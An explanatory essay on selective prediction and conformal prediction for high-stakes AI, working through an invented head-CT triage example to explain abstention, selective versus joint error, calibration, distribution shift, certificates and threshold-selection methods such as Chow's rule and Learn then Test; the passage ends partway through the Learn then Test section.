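# Guaranteed abstention in high-stakes AI: the statistics and the case for requiring it by law

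## What it means for an AI system to abstain under a guarantee

In selective prediction, a machine-learning system answers only the cases on which it appears reliable and abstains on the rest, giving no answer. If it sends those cases to a person or another process, it defers, and that person or process is the fallback. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives typical examples: a diagnostic model flags a case for a radiologist when it cannot tell whether a tumour is benign, and a lending model passes a borderline application to a human analyst. Statisticians have worked out how to attach guarantees to this behaviour. With suitable data, a developer can state a limit on how often the system's answers are wrong, along with the chance that the limit fails.

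Emergency doctors order a CT scan of the head after an injury or when they suspect a stroke, and some results are urgent. Before they give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, for instance, they have to rule out bleeding inside the skull. Bleeding, raised pressure and fractures appear in only a small fraction of scans, according to *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings* (2018), so a tool that sorted the queue could get those scans read sooner. Such a tool could label each scan "urgent" or "normal", or return no label. Urgent scans would go to the top of the radiologist's list and normal ones to the bottom, while unlabeled scans would keep the place they would have had anyway.

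Doctors may well prefer a tool that abstains to one that shows a percentage on every scan. Researchers interviewed four hospital clinicians for *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021). One of them, who did not want software to show radiologists figures like 83% or 87%, asked, "Is it good enough or is it not?" A tool that abstains makes that decision before the radiologist sees a label.

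### A thousand scans

The tool has a classifier that picks each scan's label, a confidence score that ranks scans by how trustworthy their labels appear, and a threshold. It answers when the score is at or above the threshold and abstains when the score is below it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) describe selective classifiers in these terms in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*.

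Choosing the threshold requires calibration data, meaning cases with known answers that the developers did not use in training. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 such scans, and radiologists found 100 of them urgent. The figures in this table are invented.

| Confidence score | Scans | Urgent in fact | Wrong labels | Urgent scans labelled "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 500 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
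| 0.80 to just under 0.95 | 300 | 30 | 19 | 8 |
| Under 0.80 | 200 | 50 | 56 | 20 |
| All scans | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 30 |

With the threshold at 0.80, the tool answers 500 + 300 = 800 of the 1,000 scans and defers the other 200, so its answer rate is 80%. Of the answers, 5 + 19 = 24 are wrong. The selective error, which is the error rate among answered cases only, is 24/800 = 3%. The joint error, which is the share of all cases that are both answered and wrong, is 24/1,000 = 2.4%. The joint error always equals the answer rate times the selective error (here 0.80 × 3%).

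A doctor looking at a scan that the tool has labelled "normal" needs the selective error, while a manager who wants to know how many wrong labels to expect per thousand patients needs the joint error. But a developer can lower the joint error just by making the tool answer less often. A tool that answers only 100 of the 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong has a joint error of 2%, better than the 2.4% above, although one in five of its answers is wrong. Some published guarantees limit only the joint error. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026), which concerns route choice in self-driving cars, bounds the chance that a system certifies a trajectory falsely. It includes an explicit warning that the bound is not a guarantee about the certified trajectories taken by themselves.

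Moving the threshold changes all three numbers.

| Threshold | Answer rate | Selective error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500/1,000 = 50% | 5/500 = 1% | 5/1,000 = 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 800/1,000 = 80% | 24/800 = 3% | 24/1,000 = 2.4% |
| 0 (answers everything) | 1,000/1,000 = 100% | 80/1,000 = 8% | 80/1,000 = 8% |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective error against the answer rate. Here it runs from 1% error at a 50% answer rate to 3% at 80% and 8% at 100%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat this curve as the full performance profile of a selective classifier. The curve climbs slowly and then steeply because the last 200 scans bring 56 of the 80 errors, which is the pattern a good confidence score produces. A second tool could have the same accuracy on all 1,000 scans but a confidence score that carried no information. Its 80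 errors would be spread evenly across the score's values, so its selective error would stay near 8% at any threshold and abstaining would not reduce it.

Researchers often report single points from the curve, as in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which gives the error at answer rates of 80% and 90%. Others summarize the whole curve by the area beneath it. Traub and colleagues object that this area gives too much weight to errors made at high confidence, and they propose plotting the joint error instead. When they compared 13 kinds of confidence score on six datasets, this change substantially altered the ranking of the scores on five of them. So a claim that one abstaining system beats another can depend on which summary the developers chose.

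### Two meanings of "coverage"

In "risk-coverage curve", "coverage" means the answer rate, but in conformal prediction it means how often a set of possible answers contains the true one. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a model's output into such a set. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) uses the example of a patient who has disease A, B, C or D. An ordinary classifier might name B, while a conformal predictor at the 95% level might return B and D. Across many patients, the returned set includes the true disease at least 95% of the time. The terms "answer rate" and "set coverage" distinguish the two meanings.

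A conformal version of the scan tool can return "urgent", "normal", or both labels. Returning both tells the doctor nothing, so it amounts to an abstention. Rabanser describes the general rule, which is to abstain whenever the set is too large to be useful. Suppose the set coverage is exactly 95%, so that 50 of 1,000 sets miss the true label, and the tool returns both labels on 400 scans. Those 400 sets cannot be wrong, so all 50 misses are among the 600 single-label answers, and the selective error is 50/600, or 8.3%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as having "95% coverage", but buyers might wrongly take that to mean that it answers 95% of scans or that 95% of its answers are right.

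Specialists do not always distinguish the senses of "coverage" either. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) combine the two methods and use "coverage" for both quantities. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) uses "selective coverage" for the share of inputs answered, which at least distinguishes the two.

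### Old scans and new ones

This arithmetic covers only the 1,000 scans that the hospital already has. Applying it to the next patient requires an assumption, which in conformal prediction is usually exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain it informally as the data being equally likely to appear in any order. The assumption holds if, after the next scan is shuffled into the pile of 1,000, nothing in the pile gives a clue about which scan arrived last. This is true of scans drawn independently from one population, and of scans picked at random, without replacement, from a fixed archive.

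A hospital could break the guarantee by installing a new scanner or merging with a clinic whose patients are older. Either change could cause a distribution shift, which is a difference between the population behind the calibration data and the population the system is used on. Bellotti and Zhao separate selection bias, where the development data come from a different sort of people, from population drift, where the population has changed over time. Their example of selection bias is a credit model built on mostly male, older cardholders and then applied to younger applicants, more of them women.

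Another way to sort shifts is by what stays the same. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, define a covariate shift as one in which the inputs change but their relation to the right answer does not. For example, the department might see more elderly patients, while any given image still means what it meant before. In a label shift, the mix of right answers changes, but urgent scans still look the same.

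Label shift can greatly increase a tool's selective error even when the software stays the same. With the threshold at 0.80, the tool answered 50 urgent scans and got 10 wrong (20%), and answered 750 normal scans and got 14 wrong (just under 2%). If it moves to a trauma centre where 200 of every 800 answered scans are urgent, and both error rates hold, it will mislabel 40 urgent scans and about 11 normal ones. Its selective error rises from 3% to 6.4%. Shift can also disrupt the confidence score itself, and Rabanser notes that the system may then abstain far too often or answer cases unlike anything in its training data.

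### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a statement that selective error in a named population is below a stated limit, at a stated confidence. For the scan tool, it might read: "With 95% confidence, among adults scanned in this hospital's emergency department in 2026, the tool answers at least 75% of scans, and fewer than 5% of its answers are wrong."

The population comes first because the rest depends on it. This certificate would give the trauma centre above no assurance, even though the centre runs identical software. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that its formal guarantees apply only to the certified distribution.

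The error limit needs a definition of error. A 3% selective error counts false alarms and missed emergencies together, and the tool still mislabels 20% of the urgent scans it answers. The limit is also a marginal guarantee, which means it holds on average over the whole population but not necessarily for any particular group. Priye and colleagues make the same point about patient subgroups and propose a separate limit for each group that matters. This requires more data, because each group needs enough answered calibration cases of its own.

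The guarantee includes a confidence level because calibration data are only a sample. The hospital saw 24 errors in 800 answers, but another 800 answers from the same population might have contained 35. If the hospital fixed the threshold beforehand, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 4.2% on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that the tool has labelled a particular patient correctly. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times with fresh scans, the computed upper limit would fall below the true error rate at most one time in twenty.

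The guarantee holds only if the developer fixes certain choices before looking at the certification sample. Priye and colleagues list the confidence score, the division into groups, the order for testing candidate thresholds, and the population. If a team tries thresholds freely and reports the one that happens to do best, the stated confidence no longer applies to that threshold.

Not all certificates in the literature include a promised answer rate, but Yu and Liu (2026) argue in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* that they should. Without a minimum rate, a tool can look safe by abstaining on nearly everything. Yu and Liu also add a measure of the value of the answers minus the loss from abstentions. Suppose each answer saves the department four minutes and each deferral loses it one. At a threshold of 0.80, the tool answers 80% of scans and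 saves an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3 minutes per scan. A threshold of 0.95 has a third of the selective error but saves only 1.5 minutes. The hospital has to decide which threshold is better, because the statistics cannot settle it.

Average accuracy, the figure developers most often report, includes none of this. When the scan tool must label all 1,000 scans, it gets 920 right, an accuracy of 92%. A program that labelled every scan "normal" would be 90% accurate and miss every urgent patient.

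A certificate also differs from the confidence that a model states about its own answer. When a model attaches "95% sure" to a label, that figure is itself a model output and can be wrong. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Many models are not calibrated. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on questions about medical images, measuring confidence by asking each question 20 times and checking how well the answers agreed. All eight were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, averaged 95.4% confidence and got 65.1% right. Results for text are more mixed. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models for a confidence figure on 500 medical exam questions. Only GPT-5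 was comparatively well calibrated, and it was slightly underconfident. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

Overconfidence alone does not rule out safe abstention, because a threshold uses only the order of the scores. If the scan tool reported 0.99 wherever it now reports 0.80, and kept every scan in the same order, the hospital could move the threshold to 0.99 and get the same 800 answers with the same 24 errors. Bad ordering is the more serious problem, and correcting the scale does not fix it. Byun and colleagues applied a standard correction that cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on closed questions from 0.243 to 0.038 in mid-sized models. But in one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one (with confidence measured by repeated asking) stayed at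 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A threshold on such a score rejects right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in two small medical models, whose stated confidence could not usefully separate right answers from wrong ones on questions that took several steps of clinical reasoning.

A regulator could require a certificate of this kind before AI can be sold for use in medicine, law or finance. Whether that would protect anyone depends on whether a limit established on one population holds for the people the tool is used on, and on what happens to people when it abstains on their cases. Mathematicians have proved what follows when the assumptions hold and, in some cases, what still holds when they fail. Experimenters have deliberately violated the assumptions and counted the errors. Studies of use can show how doctors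 and other professionals respond when a system abstains, and the legal texts determine whether a regulator may already demand a certificate or would need new powers.

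## Theory: what conformal prediction guarantees

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. Angelopoulos and colleagues date its earliest written form to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik. In 2002 Papadopoulos and others in the group introduced split conformal prediction, which needs far less computation and is the version most practitioners now use.

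### The algorithm and its proof

Split conformal prediction starts from a trained model and a set of calibration cases. It has three steps.

1. The developer picks a conformal score, a number that is high when a label fits a case badly. (It runs in the opposite direction to the confidence score of the scan tool.) A simple choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label.
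2. The developer computes this score for the true label of every calibration case, sorts the results, and takes the *k*-th smallest as the threshold. Here *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration cases and α is the miss rate, the share of sets that may leave out the true label. With 99 cases and a miss rate of 10%, *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90.
3. For a new case, the software computes the score of every possible label and returns all the labels that score at or below the threshold.

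Suppose the 90th smallest score among 99 calibration scans is 0.70. A label is then included in the set if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 30%. A scan that the classifier rates 85% normal and 15% urgent gets only the label "normal", while a 60–40 scan gets both labels. If the threshold were 0.40, a label would need a probability of at least 60%, and a 55–45 scan would get no label at all. Empty sets occur when the classifier is more accurate than the target requires.

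To prove this, suppose we rank the new scan's score for its true label, which nobody knows yet, among the 99 calibration scores from smallest to largest. If the 100 scans are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score does not exceed the 90th smallest calibration score, which means that at most 89 calibration scores lie below it. This happens when the new score ranks 90th or lower, so the chance that the set contains the true label is 90 in 100.

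With other sample sizes, the rounding in step 2 can raise set coverage slightly. For 98 scans, *k* is 89.1 rounded up to 90, and set coverage is 90/99, or 90.9%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the general result that, without ties, set coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), which for 99 scans means between 90% and 91%. Ties can push it higher. With very small samples, the sets are valid but useless because they include every label. With eight scans, for example, *k* is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method returns every label every time. For a miss rate of 1%, the method needs at least 99 calibration cases before it can exclude any label.

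The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, though a poor model needs larger sets to reach 90%. The developer must fix the score before looking at the calibration data. Scores from the training scans would be too low, because the model was fitted to those scans. Even calibrating two models on the same data and keeping whichever had the smaller errors there can break the guarantee, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. Full conformal prediction, the original version, avoids splitting the data but requires retraining the model for every possible answer to every new case. Conformal risk control extends the same reasoning to losses other than a missed label, and weighted and adaptive methods keep part of the guarantee when the data are not exchangeable.

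### One hospital has one calibration sample

The 90% is an average over random draws of both the next patient and the scans in the calibration sample. But a hospital draws its calibration sample once and then uses the resulting threshold on thousands of patients. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that long-run set coverage for that hospital will be a fixed number that is not exactly 90%.

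If the scans are independent draws from one population and the scores do not tie, we can calculate exactly how far the coverage of the hospital's prediction sets is likely to be from 90%. The 99 calibration scores' percentiles in the whole population behave like 99 random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage equals the 90th smallest of them. It therefore follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or about 3 percentage points.

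If many hospitals each followed the procedure correctly, calibrating on 99 scans of their own, set coverage would be below 90% at about 46% of them and below 85% at about 6%. Larger samples narrow the spread, but halving it takes four times as many cases.

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of set coverage | Chance that set coverage is below 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3.0 points | 24% |
| 999 | 0.95 points | 2% |
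| 9,999 | 0.3 points | less than one in a million |

*A Gentle Introduction* concludes that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), which uses the method to label cells, gives the same rule of thumb for a 10% miss rate, because about 96% of calibration samples of that size produce prediction sets with coverage between 88% and 92%. A sample of that size is less precise, relative to the target, at the low miss rates a hospital might want. With a 1% target and 999 calibration cases, the actual miss rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across calibration samples, nearly a third of the target.

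A developer who wants a guarantee about one particular calibration sample can get it by choosing a higher threshold. With 99 scans, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th keeps the miss rate at or below 10% for about 97% of calibration samples. (The 94th does so for slightly less than 95%.) With 999 scans, the developer needs roughly the 915th to reach 95%, so the safety margin shrinks from 5 points to about 1.5. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives both this binomial calculation and a simpler formula, in which the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The simpler formula is cruder, giving a margin of 3.9 points for 999 cases and δ = 5%. Both versions assume independent draws, since exchangeability alone does not ensure that a larger sample's percentiles approach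 the population's.

Auditing such a system adds further random variation because the test sample is also finite, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) treats this variation separately. If the hospital calibrates on 99 scans and then counts misses on 100 new ones, the observed set coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A result of 84% would be unlucky, but it would not show that the system was faulty.

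Vovk ran the method on a standard spam dataset of 4,601 messages. He split the messages at random eight times, each time training a classifier on 2,602, calibrating on 999 and testing on 1,000, with a target miss rate of 5%. The observed miss rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Chance in calibration and testing, and some randomness in training, contributed to that spread, but a single user of the method would have faced the same variation.

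### Why no method can promise 90% to each patient

Vovk's spam results also show that error rates can differ between classes, a problem that more data will not fix. Averaged over the eight splits, the sets missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate email and 9.1% of spam. Both figures are compatible with a target of about 5% overall, because the guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it applies to all email taken together and not to each class.

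Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) illustrate the complaint with a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are right for 95% of patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they were right often enough for everyone older. A patient would like a conditional guarantee, under which the range contains the true value at least 95% of the time among people with exactly the same features as them.

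No useful method can give that guarantee without assumptions about the population. Vovk proved a version of this for classification, building on a result by Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α for each individual in every possible population. Then for any patient whose exact features have zero probability of recurring, as is usual with continuous measurements, the method must include *every* label with probability at least 1 − α. At a 10% miss rate, the scan tool would have to include "urgent" and "normal" at least 90% of the time each, whatever the image looked like. It would therefore return both labels on at least 80% of scans. With four possible diseases, the average set would contain at least 3.6 of them.

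The reason is that a finite sample cannot rule out a rare exception. Take a scan that looks plainly normal, and imagine a second population identical to the hospital's except that one patient in ten million has exactly this scan and is urgent. Everybody in the second population with exactly this scan is urgent, so a method whose guarantee holds there must include "urgent" for this scan at least 90% of the time. But a sample of 1,000 from the second population has at most a one in 10,000 chance of containing such a patient, and otherwise it looks just like a sample from the hospital's population. The method must therefore include "urgent" for this scan in the hospital's population too, at least 89.99% of the time. Making the exception rarer pushes this figure up to 90%, and the same argument works for any scan and any label.

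The theorem is about guarantees that hold in *every* population, however unusual. If similar patients have similar outcomes, a method can learn about one patient from others like them. Barber and colleagues cite work that achieves individual coverage under smoothness assumptions of this kind, in the limit of unlimited data. Vovk also points to useful individual guarantees under a standard linear model with normally distributed errors. But anyone relying on such a guarantee also has to trust its assumptions, and most of the appeal of conformal prediction was that it avoided this.

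A weaker goal is 95% set coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Running the ordinary method at 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the misses fall on one tenth of the patients, they amount to only 5% of that tenth. But it makes the ranges much wider for everybody. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical outcomes, no method can achieve this goal with substantially narrower ranges on average than this approach and its close variants.

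The weaker demand helps little because it must hold for every subgroup. Since no two patients have the same measurements, a list of measurements can pick out any set of patients, including those whose outcomes were most surprising. A guarantee for every subgroup must therefore also cover the people the method would otherwise have missed. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility proofs for estimating the average or median outcome of patients with given features. Nguyen and colleagues point to more recent work by Gibbs and others on goals between the population average and the individual.

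### Groups named in advance

If the developer names the groups beforehand, Mondrian conformal prediction can guarantee coverage within each one. It computes a separate threshold for each group, using only the calibration cases in that group. The rank argument then applies within each group. A new patient under 25 is exchangeable with the calibration patients under 25, so the set coverage for under-25s is at least 90%.

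The categories can also depend on the true label, which is probably more useful for the scan tool. Nobody knows a new scan's label in advance, so the software tries each possible label in turn. It compares the scan's "urgent" score with the scores of urgent calibration scans only, and its "normal" score with those of normal ones. This ensures that at least 90% of urgent scans get a set that includes "urgent", a guarantee the ordinary method does not give. When Vovk calibrated by label in the spam experiment, average miss rates were 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam.

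The guarantee covers only the categories the developer chose. Under the ordinary method, the miss rate in Vovk's data was 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for those with many. Calibrating by label gives no guarantee for either of these groups. The guarantee is also only an average within each category, so a threshold for under-25s can still fail for most under-25s who have a particular condition.

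Finer categories need more data. Of the 1,000 calibration scans in the invented hospital, 100 were urgent, so the threshold for "urgent" is set from 100 cases, and the set coverage for urgent scans has a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the hospital also split patients into five equal age bands, each band would have 20 urgent scans, and the standard deviation of their coverage would be over 6 points. If a band had fewer than nine urgent scans, the software would have to include "urgent" for every patient in that band. Vovk advises keeping at least about 100 cases in a typical category.

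Real groups overlap, since a patient can be under 25, diabetic and female. Barber and colleagues protect every sufficiently large group on a list by computing a threshold for each one and giving each patient the highest threshold among the groups they belong to. Whether the ranges stay reasonably narrow depends on the list's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration cases, the ranges are close to the best that this kind of method could produce. Once it passes about twice that number, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee requires ranges as wide as those needed to protect every conceivable subgroup.

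Given enough data, a regulator could therefore ask for prediction-set coverage by sex, age band or diagnosis, but not sensibly for a distribution-free guarantee for each patient.

### Set coverage does not certify abstention

The coverage guarantee does not extend to the answers of a tool that abstains unless its set has exactly one member. In the earlier example, set coverage was 95% but selective error was 8.3%. Selective error can be as high as the miss rate divided by the answer rate. With 100 misses in 1,000 cases, the maximum is 12.5% for a tool that answers 800 cases and 50% for one that answers 200.

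The selective error can actually reach this bound. With two labels, every miss is either an empty set or a wrong answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses this to show that the error rate of single-label sets is the miss rate minus the share of empty sets, all divided by the share of single-label sets. If there are no empty sets and the miss rate is exactly 10%, a tool that answers 80% of scans will have a selective error of 12.5%. If 40 of the 100 misses in 1,000 scans are empty sets, which the tool can treat as abstentions, the selective error drops to 60/800, or 7.5%. With more than two labels the bound may be loose, since a set naming two diseases out of four can also miss, and the tool would have abstained on that case anyway.

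The conformal guarantee thus bounds the joint error but not the selective error. Exchangeability held for the whole stream of patients, but the tool then selects some of them, and those may not resemble the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same effect in drug discovery. If chemists follow up only the compounds with the highest predicted benefit, set coverage among those compounds may be far below the stated rate.

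Calibrating by label does not solve this either. Suppose the sets miss exactly 10% of urgent scans and 10% of normal ones, and no set is empty. Then 90 of the 900 normal scans get the single label "urgent", as do at most 90 of the 100 urgent scans. At least half of the tool's "urgent" answers are therefore wrong, even though both guarantees hold. The developer also cannot make "answered" one of the Mondrian categories, because categories have to be fixed before anyone computes the thresholds, and the thresholds determine which cases the tool answers.

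Some methods aim for more single-label sets. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) chooses its score to balance small sets against frequent single-label ones, and reports a better balance than earlier methods. More single-label sets help because the same 100 misses give a selective error of 10.5% over 950 answers, compared with 12.5% over 800. But the method still guarantees only marginal set coverage, and in a two-label problem without empty sets, the selective error cannot fall below the miss rate.

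The other obvious remedy is to demand a lower miss rate. This works up to a point for a good classifier, because the tool drops its doubtful answers first. But the developer doesn't know beforehand how many answers will remain, and so can't calculate the selective error from the target miss rate. The remedy fails completely for a classifier that ignores the image and draws the probability of "urgent" at random, evenly between 0 and 1. With a large calibration sample and a 10% miss rate, the threshold is about 0.90. The tool returns both labels on about 800 of 1,000 scans and answers the other 200, getting about 100 wrong. Lowering the miss rate to 1% raises set coverage to 99%, but the tool then answers about 20 scans and gets about 10 wrong, so the selective error is still 50%.

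## Theory: bounding the error rate among answered cases

Limiting set misses does not bound selective error, so a developer who wants to bound it has to choose the threshold for answering another way. The oldest method is to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of abstaining, and C. K. Chow published a rule for this in a 1957 paper on character recognition.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs the hospital 20 times as much as a deferral, and a right label costs nothing. If the best label for a scan has a 10% chance of being wrong, answering costs on average 0.10 × 20 = 2 times as much as deferring, so the tool should abstain. If the chance of error is 3%, answering costs 0.6 times as much as deferring, so the tool should answer. The break-even chance of error is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error, which here is 1/20, or 5%. Choosing the option with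 the lower expected cost in every case gives the lowest possible average cost.

With two labels, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error, the best rule is never to abstain.

Some errors can also do more harm than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 500 to a missed emergency, 10 to a false alarm and 2 to a deferral. Labelling a scan "normal" has a lower expected loss than deferring it only if the probability that it is urgent is below 2/500, or 0.4%. Labelling it "urgent" has a lower expected loss than deferring it only if the probability that it is normal is below 2/10, or 20%. The tool should therefore abstain whenever the probability of "urgent" is between 0.4% and 80%. A single confidence threshold cannot reproduce this rule, because "normal" needs 99.6% confidence and "urgent" only 80%.

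Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the error rate of such a system follows from its abstention rates alone. Suppose lowering the break-even point from 10% to 9% makes the tool abstain on another 2% of scans. Each of those scans had a 9% to 10% chance of a wrong label, so the joint error falls by 0.18 to 0.20 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the joint error at any threshold without labelled cases.

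All of this requires the true probability of each label, and a model's confidence is often far from it. The costs are also hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot, where it is hard to say how bad handing control back to the driver is compared with a misclassification. They prefer to set a limit on selective error and answer as many cases as possible within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this approach as the bounded-improvement model.

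A tool with a 5% break-even point can answer different cases from one with a 5% limit on selective error. Among the 1,000 invented scans, labels with a confidence score of 0.95 or more were wrong 1% of the time, labels between 0.80 and 0.95 were wrong 6.3% of the time, and the rest were wrong 28% of the time. If these rates are the true ones, a tool that follows Chow's rule with a 5% break-even point answers only the 500 scans with scores of 0.95 or more. A 5% limit on selective error allows it to answer the next 300 as well, because the average error rate over all 800 answers is 3%. A doctor who receives one of those 300 answers still faces a 6.3% chance that it is wrong, which is above the 5% limit.

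### Can a tool never be wrong?

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked which combinations of selective error and answer rate a learner can reach from a finite training sample, whatever the population. They paid special attention to zero error. A tool that always abstains makes no errors, so the question is how many cases a tool can answer without error.

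El-Yaniv and Wiener assumed that some rule in a known family gives the right label every time. Suppose a scan is urgent exactly when the volume of blood exceeds some unknown cut-off, specified in tenths of a millilitre. If the largest bleed labelled "normal" in the training data is 2.1 ml and the smallest labelled "urgent" is 2.6 ml, the cut-off must lie between them. A tool that abstains in that gap and answers everywhere else cannot make an error. The general strategy is to answer only where every rule that fits the training data gives the same label. They proved that no other error-free strategy answers more cases. For a finite family of rules, the guaranteed upper limit on the abstention rate is inversely proportional to the number of training cases.

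For infinite families, the guaranteed answer rate can fall to zero. Linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of measurements with a cut-off, are one such family, and El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a population in which any error-free learner of this kind must abstain on every case. They also showed that a useful answer rate is possible for easier populations, such as mixtures of normal distributions. But these results assume that a perfect rule exists. In medicine, two scans that look alike can have different right answers, so a practical certificate has to allow an error rate above zero.

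### An exact bound at one threshold

If the developer fixes the threshold before seeing the certification cases, and those cases are independent draws from one population, then each answered case has the same unknown chance of being wrong, and the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. In 1934 Clopper and Pearson showed how to turn the observed number of errors into an upper limit on the true error rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is the error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would occur 5% of the time.

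This calculation gave the 4.2% limit for the scan tool's 24 errors in 800 answers. Simpler formulas give looser limits. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, gives the observed 3% plus √(ln 20/1,600), or 7.3%.

Testing many thresholds weakens the guarantee because each one is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose 20 candidates all have true error rates just above the limit, each with up to a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests at neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases, which lowers this figure, but it can still be well above 5%.

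The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of tests. With 20 thresholds, each test gets 0.25% instead of 5%. Certifying a 1% limit with no errors observed then requires 597 answered cases instead of 299. With 1,000 thresholds it requires 986, so the number of cases required grows slowly as tests are added.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

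The algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* reduces the number of tests by searching. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, labelled cases, a target for selective error and a permitted chance of failure.

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, so that the tool answers about half of them, and count the errors among those answers.
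3. Compute the exact binomial limit, using the permitted chance of failure divided by the number of search steps.
4. If the limit is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway down the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat until the range closes, then report the last threshold and its limit.

With 1,000 scans, the search takes 10 steps (log₂ 1,000, rounded up). At 95% overall confidence, each step is therefore allowed a 0.5% chance of failure. If the target error rate is 5%, and the first test finds 5 errors among the 500 most confident scans, the upper limit on the error rate is 2.8%. That is below the target, so the next threshold answers 750 scans. A test with 24 errors in 800 answers would give a limit of 4.9%, compared with 4.2% for a threshold fixed in advance. The limit at the last threshold can exceed the target, particularly if the confidence score is poor,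 so the user has to read the reported limit as well as the target.

The argument for dividing by 10 has a gap. The search runs 10 tests, but the results of the early tests determine which thresholds the later ones use. Dividing by 10 still works if the true selective error always falls as the threshold rises, because then only one path through the search can lead to a first false pass. If the error rate moves up and down, the search could reach an unsafe threshold by many paths, and dividing by 10 no longer accounts for every chance of a false pass.

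Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on standard image collections, allowing a 0.1% chance of failure. They calibrated it on about 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and about 25,000 from ImageNet, which has a thousand. The test sets were the same size. The ImageNet rows below are for the ResNet-50 network.

| Images | Target | Answer rate in the test | Selective error in the test |
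|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 79% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 49% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet | 10% | 65% | 9.9% |

The selective error stayed under the target in every row, but the share of cases answered varied greatly. With a 5% target, the tool answered almost all of CIFAR-10 and about half of ImageNet. The networks are old, and a better one would answer more. The share answered also depends on the confidence score. When another network answered 60% of ImageNet, the error was 10% with the network's highest class probability as the score, and more than 20% with a score based on repeated runs with parts of the network switched off. The guarantee is valid with either score, but with the weaker one the tool must abstain far more often to meet the same target.

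### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The developer lists candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its selective error exceeds the limit. The p-value is the chance of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer if the true rate were exactly at the limit. It is about 0.4% for 24 errors in 800 answers and a limit of 5%. If the p-value is small enough, the developer rejects the hypothesis and certifies the threshold.

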